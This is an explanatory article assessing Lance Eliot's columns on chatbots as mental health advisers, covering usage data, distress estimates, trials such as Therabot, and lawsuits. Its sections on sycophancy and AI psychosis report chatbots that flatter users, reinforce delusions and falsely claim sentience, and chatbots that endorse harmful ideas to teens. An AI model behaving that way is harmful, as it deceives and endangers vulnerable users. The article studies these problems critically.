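# Lance Eliot on generative AI as a mental health advisor or therapist

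## Eliot's columns and the number of people who ask chatbots for help

Lance Eliot is an artificial intelligence specialist in California who writes a column for Forbes. Since January 2023 he has often written about people who tell ChatGPT or a similar program about their worries, low moods and family troubles, and treat the reply as advice. Such programs run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that companies train on large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. Eliot holds that an enormous number of people already do this, that it helps some and harms others, and that society has let the practice spread without measuring the result. How far to trust him on this depends partly on what he knows and partly on how many people actually use chatbots this way.

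### The author and his column

Thinkers360's *Lance Eliot*, a profile for people who hire speakers and consultants, lists him as founder and chief executive of Techbrium, a "Stanford Fellow" and a Forbes columnist. It gives AI as his only field of expertise and lists no clinical training. CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?* describes him as a computer scientist. In his Substack newsletter, *AI For Mental Health*, Eliot uses the title "Dr." without naming a field. These descriptions give no reason to read his columns as anything other than the work of an AI specialist, though they don't rule out clinical training, which a short profile could omit.

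Eliot wrote about other subjects before he turned to mental health. The Thinkers360 page lists 25 of his columns from 24 March to 15 June 2022. Nearly all are about AI ethics, and all of them mention self-driving cars. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 1 January 2023, Eliot published a column on the people who were already consulting it about their mental health. Currier (2023) shared the column with readers of an ethics blog the next day, in *People Are Eagerly Consulting Generative AI ChatGPT For Mental Health Advice*.

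In *A Year’s Worth Of Analyses And Insights About The Latest In AI*, Eliot counts nearly 100 articles he wrote on AI and mental health in 2025, so the whole series very probably exceeds 100. His Substack posts from early 2025 include one on chatbots that advise on every disorder in DSM-5 (the manual American clinicians use for diagnosis), one on a clinical trial of a therapy chatbot, and one on AI pep talks for people who feel flat after a holiday. The retailer DiscountMags also sells a book of his on AI and therapy that grew out of the columns.

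Eliot reached a television audience on 7 April 2024, when CBS broadcast the 60 Minutes episode *Dr Kuznetzov, Your Chatbot Will See You Now, The Ring* (2024), which included a segment on chatbots as mental health support. In the CBS article on the same subject, a psychologist and a social worker talk about patients, while Eliot explains the technology, which works out "how words associate with each other" from a vast array of data.

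A typical column starts from a news item, a research paper or a policy dispute and ends with Eliot's own judgement. HMP Global's *Policymakers And Lawmakers Eyeing New Regulations To Restrict Monetization* (2026) summarises one from 3 February 2026, on the money AI companies could make from conversations about mental health. Eliot opens with the growing pressure on lawmakers to restrict the practice. He explains that companies are free to do it now because user agreements often allow broad reuse of whatever people type, the US health privacy law HIPAA generally does not cover consumer chatbots, and federal oversight of general-purpose tools is limited. He adds that a company can profit without selling the chats themselves, by inferring from them that a user is anxious or longs for stability and selling that inference for targeted marketing, often without the user noticing. He leaves lawmakers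 with a choice between "buyer beware" and new rules that would restrict these sales without losing the benefits of AI support. Reasoning of this kind can show that such sales are possible and legal, but not whether or how often they happen.

Eliot also often includes a dialogue he has had with a chatbot while playing a user with some complaint. These exchanges are useful to readers who have never used a chatbot for this purpose. But they are weak evidence, because one run of one prompt does not show how often a model would reply that way, and companies replace their models every few months.

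### Why a chatbot that nobody built for therapy gives advice

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots that were not built for therapy, but they will discuss mental health with anyone who raises it. They learn to do this from their general training. A company first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, including self-help books, medical pages and forum threads where strangers comfort one another. The company then trains the model further to give helpful replies in conversation. When a user writes that she has not slept since her divorce, the most likely continuation is sympathy and advice, so the model produces them. Developers did not have to add a counselling function, and to prevent these replies they would have to train the model to refuse.

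The companies' position has shifted. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson had described ChatGPT as a general-purpose technology that, under its terms of service, is no substitute for professional advice. Joffe, Maidment and Newby (2025), in *Can you replace your therapist with an AI chatbot?*, likewise stress that general-purpose chatbots were not designed for mental health. But that October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described how more than 170 clinicians had helped the company by writing ideal responses, rating the safety of replies and giving general guidance. In the same post, the company said ChatGPT could be "a supportive space" for people to work through their feelings. OpenAI has therefore deliberately shaped how the product handles distress, even if it never set out to build a therapist. The tests in that post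 grade the model's replies but do not follow the people who received them.

A purpose-built therapy chatbot starts with a clinical aim. Woebot, which CBS News featured in 2024, imitates cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment in which patients learn to challenge distorted thoughts. It ran on rules, and staff psychologists, doctors and computer scientists maintained its database. Writers composed questions and answers and revised them in weekly meetings, and programmers turned the result into code. This approach makes replies predictable but leaves some odd gaps. Jon LaPook, the network's chief medical correspondent, posed as a depressed user and wrote that he would "jump that bridge" when he came to it. Woebot offered him helplines when he combined the phrase with "I can't do anything about it now", but not when he used the phrase alone.

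A chatbot can start with one design and later gain features of the other. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, started out as a closed system of the same sort. But it suggested to Sharon Maxwell, who had been in treatment for an eating disorder, that she eat fewer calories and measure herself with a skinfold caliper, and the National Eating Disorders Association took it off its website. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led its development team, told CBS that her best guess was that the technology company running Tessa had added generative features, which compose new text. The company did not answer CBS's questions.

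Some newer purpose-built systems are generative from the start, like ChatGPT, and differ from it in the work done around the model. In MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025), Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association praised Dartmouth's Therabot for its grounding in psychological science, early evidence of its efficacy and safety, and the involvement of subject experts in making it.

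ChatGPT also reaches far more people than Woebot. Woebot's maker had counted 1.5 million users since the app's launch in 2017. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Zao-Sanders (2025) in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*. Most of what Eliot writes about therefore takes place on products that no clinician prescribed.

### Is mental health the most popular use?

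Eliot writes that mental health guidance is the most popular use of LLMs. The claim most likely comes from Marc Zao-Sanders, co-founder of the consultancy and software firm Filtered, who publishes a yearly ranking of what people do with generative AI. Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025) ranked "therapy/companionship" first. Others have repeated the result in stronger terms. For example, Santa Clara University's *Can AI really care?* calls it the most common reason Americans used ChatGPT in 2025, although the ranking wasn't limited to Americans or to ChatGPT.

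Zao-Sanders made the 2025 list largely by hand. He went through a year of Reddit and Quora posts, along with articles that described specific uses, and added each relevant post to the tally for its category. Expert reviewers ordered the final 100 by their qualitative judgment of usefulness and scale of impact, so the ranking is not a plain count of posts. Belshaw objected in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* that the report behind the list included no methodology.

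The top category also combines therapy with companionship. Zao-Sanders defines therapy as structured support with psychological difficulties, and companionship as ongoing social and emotional connection, sometimes romantic. He grouped them because both meet a need for emotional connection. The category's top rank therefore partly reflects people who use AI for companionship, such as those with an AI girlfriend, rather than for therapy.

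Therapy and companionship ranked first in 2025, but Zao-Sanders has since explained that they make up only about 4% of his data, which is spread over more than 100 categories. At least 20 of his top 100 uses concern writing, and a fifth fall under learning and education. Had he merged either group as he merged therapy with companionship, it would probably have taken first place. Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) covers 12,637 use cases, by its own description an order of magnitude more than in either of the two earlier years. If that means about ten times as many, the 2025 ranking had some 1,300 cases, of which roughly 50 concerned therapy or companionship.

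*New Data on How We're Really Using AI* (Gavett, 2026) presented the 2026 edition to the magazine's readers in June. This edition is more robust. Zao-Sanders and Sara Biuk gathered nearly 50,000 records from March 2025 to February 2026, added LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube as sources, and combined AI with human judgement to identify real uses. Therapy and companionship came first again. That makes a fluke less likely, but the main problem remains that people who post about their use of AI are not a representative sample of people who use it. Fortune reports a viral Reddit post whose author credited ChatGPT with helping more than "15 years of therapy" had. Few people would post like that about getting help with an email. Zao-Sanders regards this as a strength of his method, because it picks up rare but intense experiences early. His example is AI psychosis, the informal name for delusional thinking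 that appears or worsens during chatbot use. He has a point if the aim is to find out what matters to people, but the method is a poor way to find out which uses are common.

Usage logs are a better measure of how common each use is. In a working paper discussed in HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, OpenAI and academic co-authors used AI classifiers to sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. "Relationships and personal reflection" accounted for 1.9% of messages, and requests for tutoring or teaching for about 10%. Zao-Sanders argues that 1.9% is close to his own 4% and that differences in method explain the gap. That is reasonable, but it doesn't support the popular version of his finding, which is about rank, because tutoring or teaching alone was about five times as common as relationships and personal reflection.

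The logs leave out people who use ChatGPT without logging in and those who have opted out, and a question about panic attacks may well count as "seeking information" or "practical guidance" instead of personal reflection. One company's users also don't represent all chatbot users. Coding makes up 36% of Anthropic's sample, 8% of Zao-Sanders's posts and 4.2% of ChatGPT use.

The 1.9% is also a share of messages, not of people. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users send about 20 billion messages a week, or 25 each on average. If the 1.9% still held at that volume, about 380 million messages a week would concern personal matters, but they could come from a few people who write a great deal or from many who write a little.

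In a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 from early 2025, 13.1%, or about 5.4 million young people, had used generative AI for mental health advice. Among those aged 18 to 21, the share was 22.2%. Surveys count people, so a teenager who asked once counts in full but would barely affect a percentage based on message logs. The two kinds of figures are compatible: if 13.1% of users devoted one in seven of their messages to such matters, those messages would make up 1.9% of the total. The populations differ, so this calculation is only a plausibility check, and a survey of young people cannot supply a rate for adults in general.

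The evidence supports Eliot's claim that very many people turn to chatbots for this kind of help. But the ranking does not show that this is the "most popular" use of chatbots, and data from the largest usage log contradict that claim.

### Users in distress

In its October 2025 post, OpenAI also estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The technology news site The Decoder arrived at the same totals. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages for messages to 20 billion messages a week.

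| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 2 million |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 10 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 6 million |

In the suicide row, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

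OpenAI notes that some users fall into more than one group in the table, so adding the groups together would count some people more than once. The number of separate people is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they do not overlap at all. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a reliable yearly total either, because many of the same people may return from week to week.

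The estimates are also uncertain, and OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improved. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones. If a detector for psychosis wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms across 800 million users, more than the whole published estimate. The estimates can also be too low, because the detector misses some conversations and many people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot. By 2026 Harvard Business Review put ChatGPT's regular users at 900 million, and if the shares had stayed the same, the totals would have risen to 630,000 and 1.35 million.

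Signs in a chat are not diagnoses, and the percentages don't show what caused them. In any population this large, some people will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. To learn whether the conversations help or harm them, a researcher would need to know how the same people, or similar people, fare without the chatbot.

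## The benefits and harms Eliot describes

Eliot argues that chatbots can help people who would otherwise get no help. They are available at any hour wherever there is an internet connection, cost little or nothing, and have no waiting list. He also describes three harms: advice that does not suit the person, chatbots that help users build delusions, and weak safeguards (the measures companies use to stop harmful replies or direct a user in crisis to human help).

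### Help for people who cannot get a therapist

In August 2024, the US Health Resources and Services Administration counted about 122 million Americans living in areas with too few mental health professionals. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, told CBS News that stigma, insurance, cost and waiting lists also keep people from getting care, and that therapists are hard to reach during a panic attack at 2 a.m. Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped develop Tessa, said in the same report that 80% of people with "these concerns" never get any kind of help.

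ChatGPT removes more of these barriers than Woebot did. When CBS tried Woebot, people could use it only through an employer's benefit plan or a health professional, while anyone with a phone could open ChatGPT.

How much good this access does depends on what the user would have done otherwise. Eliot's argument is strong for someone six months from a first appointment, who loses little by trying a chatbot if its replies are harmless. It is weak for someone who cancels therapy because the chatbot seems to be enough, since that person may lose a great deal. Figures on the shortage of therapists do not show how many users are in each situation.

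In the survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, 92.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called the advice somewhat or very helpful. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician who worked on the survey, discusses this use of chatbots in *The AI therapist will see you now* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2025), which covers both the promise of accessible, cost-effective care and the potential for harm.

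Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a model helps them, because people like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that the 11 models it tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In its experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more.

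Price also weakens the access argument. A Columbia University group whose experiments Jutla oversees writes prompts that show clear signs of delusional thinking and gives them to versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Columbia Magazine, the chatbots responded appropriately about half the time, and the free versions failed most often and most badly. People who turn to a chatbot because they cannot afford a therapist are also the most likely to use a free version.

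### A yearly check-up by AI

In one column, Eliot discusses an annual mental health check-up by AI, similar to a yearly physical. The appeal is that a chatbot could question millions of people who never see a clinician and suggest that some of them seek care. Whether this would help depends on how many people it wrongly advises to seek care and how many it misses who need it.

Suppose 10,000 adults take the check-up and 10% of them have a depressive illness. Suppose also that the AI flags 80% of those who are ill (its sensitivity) and clears 85% of those who are well (its specificity). These figures are illustrative but not far from what short depression questionnaires achieve. Of the 1,000 ill people, the AI flags 800 and misses 200. Of the 9,000 well people, it clears 7,650 and flags 1,350. So 1,350 of the 2,150 people it flags, or 63%, are well.

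The table adds a stricter version of the same check-up and a search for a rarer illness.

| Check-up of 10,000 people | Ill and flagged | Ill and missed | Well and flagged | Share of flagged who are well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ill, sensitivity 80%, specificity 85% | 800 | 200 | 1,350 | 63% |
| 10% ill, sensitivity 60%, specificity 95% | 600 | 400 | 450 | 43% |
| 1% ill, sensitivity 80%, specificity 85% | 80 | 20 | 1,485 | 95% |

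Making the test stricter cuts false alarms by two thirds but doubles the number of ill people it misses. For the rarer illness, 19 of every 20 people with a worrying result are well. A false alarm is tolerable if a clinician can quickly correct it, but the first version of the check-up would send more than a fifth of the population to clinicians, and the shortage of clinicians was the reason for using AI. The 200 ill people it misses may not seek help because of the result.

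People can also tailor their answers. In February 2025 Eliot wrote in his newsletter about people who trick AI systems that try to detect emotions, and an employee who suspected that an employer might see the check-up's result would have good reason to do the same. A trial could test whether the check-up is worthwhile by offering it to a random half of a group and comparing the health of both halves a year later.

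### Unsuitable advice and weak safeguards

Tessa's diet tips to a woman with an eating disorder show how advice that is harmless to most readers can hurt a particular one, but a single case doesn't show how often chatbots respond badly. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs From Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues, 2025). Moore and colleagues first reviewed guidelines that medical institutions use to train and assess therapists, and used them to list what good therapy requires. They then ran two experiments on models including GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT at the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1.

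The first experiment measured stigma. The researchers gave each model short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, and of people with ordinary troubles, then asked questions such as whether it would be willing to work closely with the person. The models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression, and larger and newer models did not reliably show less.

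In the second experiment, the team wrote messages that a client might send while suicidal, hallucinating, deluded, manic or caught in obsessive thoughts, and judged each reply against the guidelines. Some messages hid the danger. In one, a user mentioned losing a job and then asked a factual question whose purpose was clear only in light of the job loss, and some chatbots simply answered it. Sixteen therapists who saw the same messages responded appropriately 93% of the time. The general-purpose models replied inappropriately about a fifth of the time, and commercial therapy chatbots about half the time. Stevie Chancellor, one of the researchers, discusses this last result on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, and the episode description calls the products built for therapy "even worse than general models like ChatGPT".

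The study concludes that these models could not safely replace a therapist. It doesn't compare using a chatbot with getting no help, which is the comparison on which Eliot's access argument depends. The researchers also used a small number of test messages and chose them to be difficult, so the error rate of one in five does not apply to ordinary conversations about exam stress.

Psychiatrist Andrew Clark (2025) tested 10 chatbots in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* by posing as three fictional troubled adolescents. He proposed six harmful or unwise ideas to each chatbot, such as dropping out of school. The chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of 60 cases, and none opposed all six. These conversations were also simulated, and one adult played every teenager.

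Companies have since improved their models, at least on their own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. An automated grader produced both percentages. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts do not share a single standard for a good answer.

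### How a chatbot could strengthen a false belief

Eliot's most serious claim is that a chatbot can help a user create a delusion, as in the reported cases of AI psychosis. The claim is plausible because chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and validating what they say even when it is wrong, and because they base their replies partly on what was said earlier in the conversation.

Sycophancy comes largely from training. Companies ask people to compare replies and then train the model to produce more of the kind people preferred, and people tend to prefer agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) blames design for engagement and the absence of mental health professionals from the product teams ("iatrogenic" means caused by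 treatment).

The journal article *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes a cycle that starts with something mundane. In an invented example, a man uses a chatbot for work emails and finds it competent. He is lonely and sleeps badly, so he starts talking to it at night about personal matters, and it never tires or judges him. One night he mentions that his neighbour's lights seem to flicker when he thinks about his ex-wife. A friend would probably laugh or look worried, but the chatbot calls it a striking observation and asks what patterns he has noticed.

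He now looks for patterns and finds some, because lights sometimes flicker anyway. When he reports them, the model generates its next reply from text that includes his earlier messages and its own encouraging replies. Another encouraging reply would fit that text better than a sudden objection. If the product has a memory feature, the theory can carry over into new conversations. The man comes to treat the chatbot as a companion who understands him, which *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* calls a "Quasi-Other". He sees less of the people who might contradict him and sleeps even less than before, and lack of sleep is itself a risk factor for psychosis.

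Researchers have checked parts of this sequence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and only one, by Yeung and colleagues, tested models. That team ran eight models through 16 scripted 12-turn conversations in which a simulated user grew steadily more deluded. All the models reinforced the delusions to some degree, and they did worse when the user hinted at the belief than when he stated it outright.

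In a newer experiment, reported in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of conversation length by giving five models the same delusional conversation at three stages. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies overall and tended to get worse as the conversation lengthened. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave safer replies and intervened more firmly when given the longer history. Long conversations therefore don't have to make a model less safe, and a user's risk depends heavily on which product he uses. All five models have successors, to which these results may not apply.

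### What the cases can and cannot show

Real conversations are harder to obtain. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and another group of colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Such claims were much more common in long conversations. The exchanges described in the theory therefore do take place, but the researchers selected people who reported harm, so the study has no comparison with heavy users who stayed well.

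Individual case reports have the same limitation, and chance alone would produce many of them. A typical estimate is that about 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would develop one each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have talked to it in the weeks before they fell ill, and some would have included it in their delusions, as earlier patients did with radio and television.

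Psychosis may also lead to heavy chatbot use. A person in the early stage of psychosis often sleeps little, withdraws from friends and searches for hidden meanings, all of which could lead to long nights with a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability comes first and heavy chatbot use then makes the illness worse. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* calls the cases rare and treats the chatbot as a new source of stress for people already predisposed to psychosis.

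Case reports are still useful evidence. When a transcript shows a chatbot praising a delusion and the patient then acting on it, it is hard to deny that the chatbot contributed, whatever caused the illness. The evidence so far supports Eliot's claim that chatbots can reinforce delusions, but nobody has yet shown how often they do so, or whether they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

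### The lawsuit of August 2025

Eliot illustrates his complaint about weak safeguards with a lawsuit from August 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT had become but let them continue because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

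OpenAI first offered its sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. That month it also acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. In its formal answer in November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it.

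These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still give harmful replies in between, and a boy with a long history of suicidal thoughts could be the user those replies would endanger most. To decide the matter, a court would need the full chat history and evidence of what OpenAI knew.

A California court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the case among the ChatGPT product liability cases, which the state is bringing together under one judge. The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project report that a related case, about a psychological breakdown, joined the same proceeding in San Francisco on 3 February 2026. Coordination does not determine whether the allegations are true.

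Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight more complaints by state attorneys general and five more by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. The eight state complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not the result of eight independent investigations.

### Using AI to treat harm from AI

In another column, Eliot suggests that AI might treat mental health problems that it helped to cause. This could work because a man who trusts only his chatbot may refuse to see a psychiatrist but still read what the chatbot writes. The chatbot also has a record of how his belief developed, which no clinician has at a first appointment.

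Some evidence suggests that talking with a model can weaken people's false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers in conspiracy theories discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their specific arguments. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. But the participants were ordinary survey volunteers, and the result may not apply to people with psychosis, because clinical delusions are defined partly by their resistance to counter-evidence.

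Eliot's proposal is open to several objections. The treating model may be as sycophantic as the one that harmed the patient, and he can steer it back to his theory or open a different chatbot that agrees with him. If part of the problem is that he spends his nights talking to software, more conversation extends the habit. Eliot warned in March 2025 that this habit can become an obsession for some people. A patient who believes that the chatbot is sentient may take its corrections as a test or a coded message. A chatbot cannot examine him, prescribe antipsychotic medication or arrange a hospital bed, and time spent with it may delay care that works better when it starts early. The company would also profit from both the harm and the treatment.

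A narrower version avoids most of these objections. The chatbot could detect the signs, stop discussing the theory and help the user reach a relative or a doctor. This would be more a safeguard than a treatment, and the better models in the Nicholls experiment already did something similar.

### Clients who arrive with a chatbot's advice

Eliot also argues that therapists now see clients whom AI advice has harmed. The therapist then has to start by undoing that harm. A client may arrive convinced of a diagnosis that a chatbot suggested, or may have stopped a treatment or left a partner with its encouragement. If the therapist simply says the chatbot is wrong, her word competes with advice that is available all night and nearly always agrees with the client. She has a better chance of persuading him if they go through the conversation together, because he can see how his own wording shaped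 the answers.

Psychiatrists have begun to give similar advice. Allen Frances, who led the task force behind the fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual, recommends in Psychiatric Times (2025) that clinicians routinely ask about chatbot use and consider it as a possible cause of a patient's symptoms. Saba and Weeks (2026) also argue for asking in *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, published in JAMA Psychiatry. Asking takes a minute and is worth doing even if harm turns out to be uncommon.

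Clinicians' impressions are nevertheless a poor measure of how common it is, because people harmed by a chatbot are more likely to see a clinician than those it helped, who may never book an appointment. Frances thinks supervised use between sessions could help, provided the therapist knows about it. Webb (2026), in *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, records that he was "intrigued and terrified" when a chatbot took seconds to write a summary almost as good as an article that had taken him many hours.

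## Therapy chatbots and therapists who work with AI

Eliot argues in his Forbes column *AI Crosses The Sacrosanct Line In Mental Health Of Being Clinical* (13 December 2025) that general-purpose chatbots have begun to treat people as well as inform them about mental health. Quotations from this and his other Forbes columns on therapy come from reposts by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

### The line between information and treatment

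Someone who looks up depression online has to work out whether a page written for everybody applies to her, and she cannot ask it questions. Eliot calls a reader in this position the "activator". A chatbot does part of this work for her by asking about her situation and adapting its answers, and it can lead her step by step to a diagnosis and a list of things to do. Eliot thinks this active tailoring belongs to clinicians and that chatbots have therefore already overstepped.

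Eliot accuses AI companies of denying this to escape responsibility. He says they argue that a model only repackages text from the internet, so a user who is harmed is in the same position as someone who read a bad web page. He calls this argument "a clever ruse" but leaves open whether courts will accept it.

It is hard to tell where information ends and treatment begins in a real conversation. Suppose a man asks a chatbot what a panic attack is. The answer is clearly information. He adds that his attacks happen on the train, and the chatbot explains why enclosed places can set them off. He asks what to do, and it suggests that he ride one stop tomorrow, stay on until the fear drops and report back. The chatbot is now guiding him through exposure, a standard treatment in which people face what they fear in small steps, yet no single message clearly turned information into treatment. The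 exercise alone doesn't settle whether this is treatment, since a self-help book could contain it. Personal tailoring doesn't settle it either, since an online questionnaire gives a personal result and a friend gives personal advice.

A more workable test would be whether the system assesses a particular person's condition, recommends a course of action and follows up on the result. Many long conversations with ChatGPT would then count as treatment, but most single questions would not. Lawmakers who want to limit AI therapy would still have to decide whether doing one of these things is enough.

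Eliot's argument also depends on how a chatbot appears to its user. A chatbot can behave like a therapist without helping the patient. In the same column, he writes that general-purpose LLMs are "not at all akin" to human therapists in capability. Researchers have to run trials to find out whether a chatbot's treatment works.

### How Therabot works

The best-known trial tested Dartmouth's Therabot, which psychologists and psychiatrists there have helped to develop since 2019. The developers put more than 100,000 hours of human work into it, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf. They further trained an LLM on therapy dialogues that experts had selected and that follow newer forms of cognitive behavioural therapy. Each time a user writes, the app sends the model a prompt, the conversation so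 far and the new message.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that when the app detects signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, it also displays a button that connects the user to emergency services or a crisis line. During the trial, staff checked Therabot's replies after they were sent and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate, whereas ChatGPT users have no clinical team following their conversations.

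Some purpose-built chatbots have a less extensive foundation. ChatMind, an app that uses solution-focused therapy (a brief method built around goals and small next steps), gets its therapeutic style from prompts and what its testers call "specialized architecture". It detects crisis language and refers the user to a national helpline. Buyers can't tell which kind of product an app is from the word "therapy" on its label.

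### The Therabot trial

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe a randomised controlled trial of 210 adults, whom they recruited through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list, so that differences between the groups could be credited to the treatment.

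For four weeks, the app prompted users every day to talk. For the next four, the prompts stopped but the app stayed available. Participants rated their own symptoms at the start, at four weeks and at eight weeks. The depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, runs from 0 to 27. For the other two conditions, the table gives Cohen's d, which is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

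| Result | Four weeks | Eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression score, Therabot | 6.13 points | 7.93 points |
| Fall in depression score, waiting list | 2.63 points | 4.22 points |
| Difference in depression score | 3.50 points | 3.71 points |
| Advantage in anxiety (d) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Advantage in weight concerns (d) | 0.82 | 0.63 |

These are good results, and only seven people dropped out. But Dartmouth publicised falls of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in eating-disorder concerns, which compare Therabot's users with their own starting point. By eight weeks, depression scores on the waiting list had also fallen, by more than half as much as in the Therabot group, so only the 3.71-point difference between the groups can count as the effect of being offered the chatbot.

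Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made about one correction for every 2,100 messages. That rate is low, but a popular product would need a great many people to supervise it as closely. At 28 interventions per 106 users, a million users would require about 264,000 interventions. The trial tested Therabot together with a team ready to step in, so its results may not hold for the software alone.

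### What a waiting list leaves unknown

A waiting list shows how similar people fare over eight weeks with nothing new. It accounts for the tendency of people who sign up at a low point to improve anyway, but not for the effects of hope, attention or daily writing about one's feelings, which only the Therabot group got. Participants knew which group they were in and rated themselves, so those with the chatbot may have rated their symptoms more leniently. People who know that a treatment is coming may also put off looking for other help.

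The trial also did not compare Therabot with a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, its senior author, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but that comparison relies on studies of other patients. About a quarter of participants were already receiving medication, psychotherapy or both. Roughly 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who answer an advertisement for a chatbot study probably like the idea of using one more than most people do.

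In his columns from December 2025 to February 2026, Eliot repeats that specialised LLMs are "still primarily in the development and testing stages". That remains a fair description of Therabot. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reported in July that the app was in beta testing and that several trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start, but it gave no new outcomes. Jacobson and Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, have since founded a company to bring Therabot to market, which is another reason to want trials by other teams.

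### Smaller gains in other trials

The effects look smaller when researchers pool many trials. A 2024 meta-analysis by Zhong and colleagues combined 18 trials with 3,477 participants. According to *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of such reviews, chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 and anxiety by 0.19 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. If depression scores vary by about six points from person to person, 0.26 is a drop of roughly a point and a half. The improvements did not last to three months, but only two of the 18 trials followed people for that long, so it is uncertain how quickly the improvements fade.

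The result is weak evidence about systems like Therabot. The review of reviews labels all 18 chatbots "AI-driven", which can mean either fixed scripts or LLMs, and the trials date from 2016 to 2024, when most chatbots under study were scripted. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, separated the two types and found a modest benefit for depression from rule-based chatbots, but no robust evidence yet for those built on LLMs.

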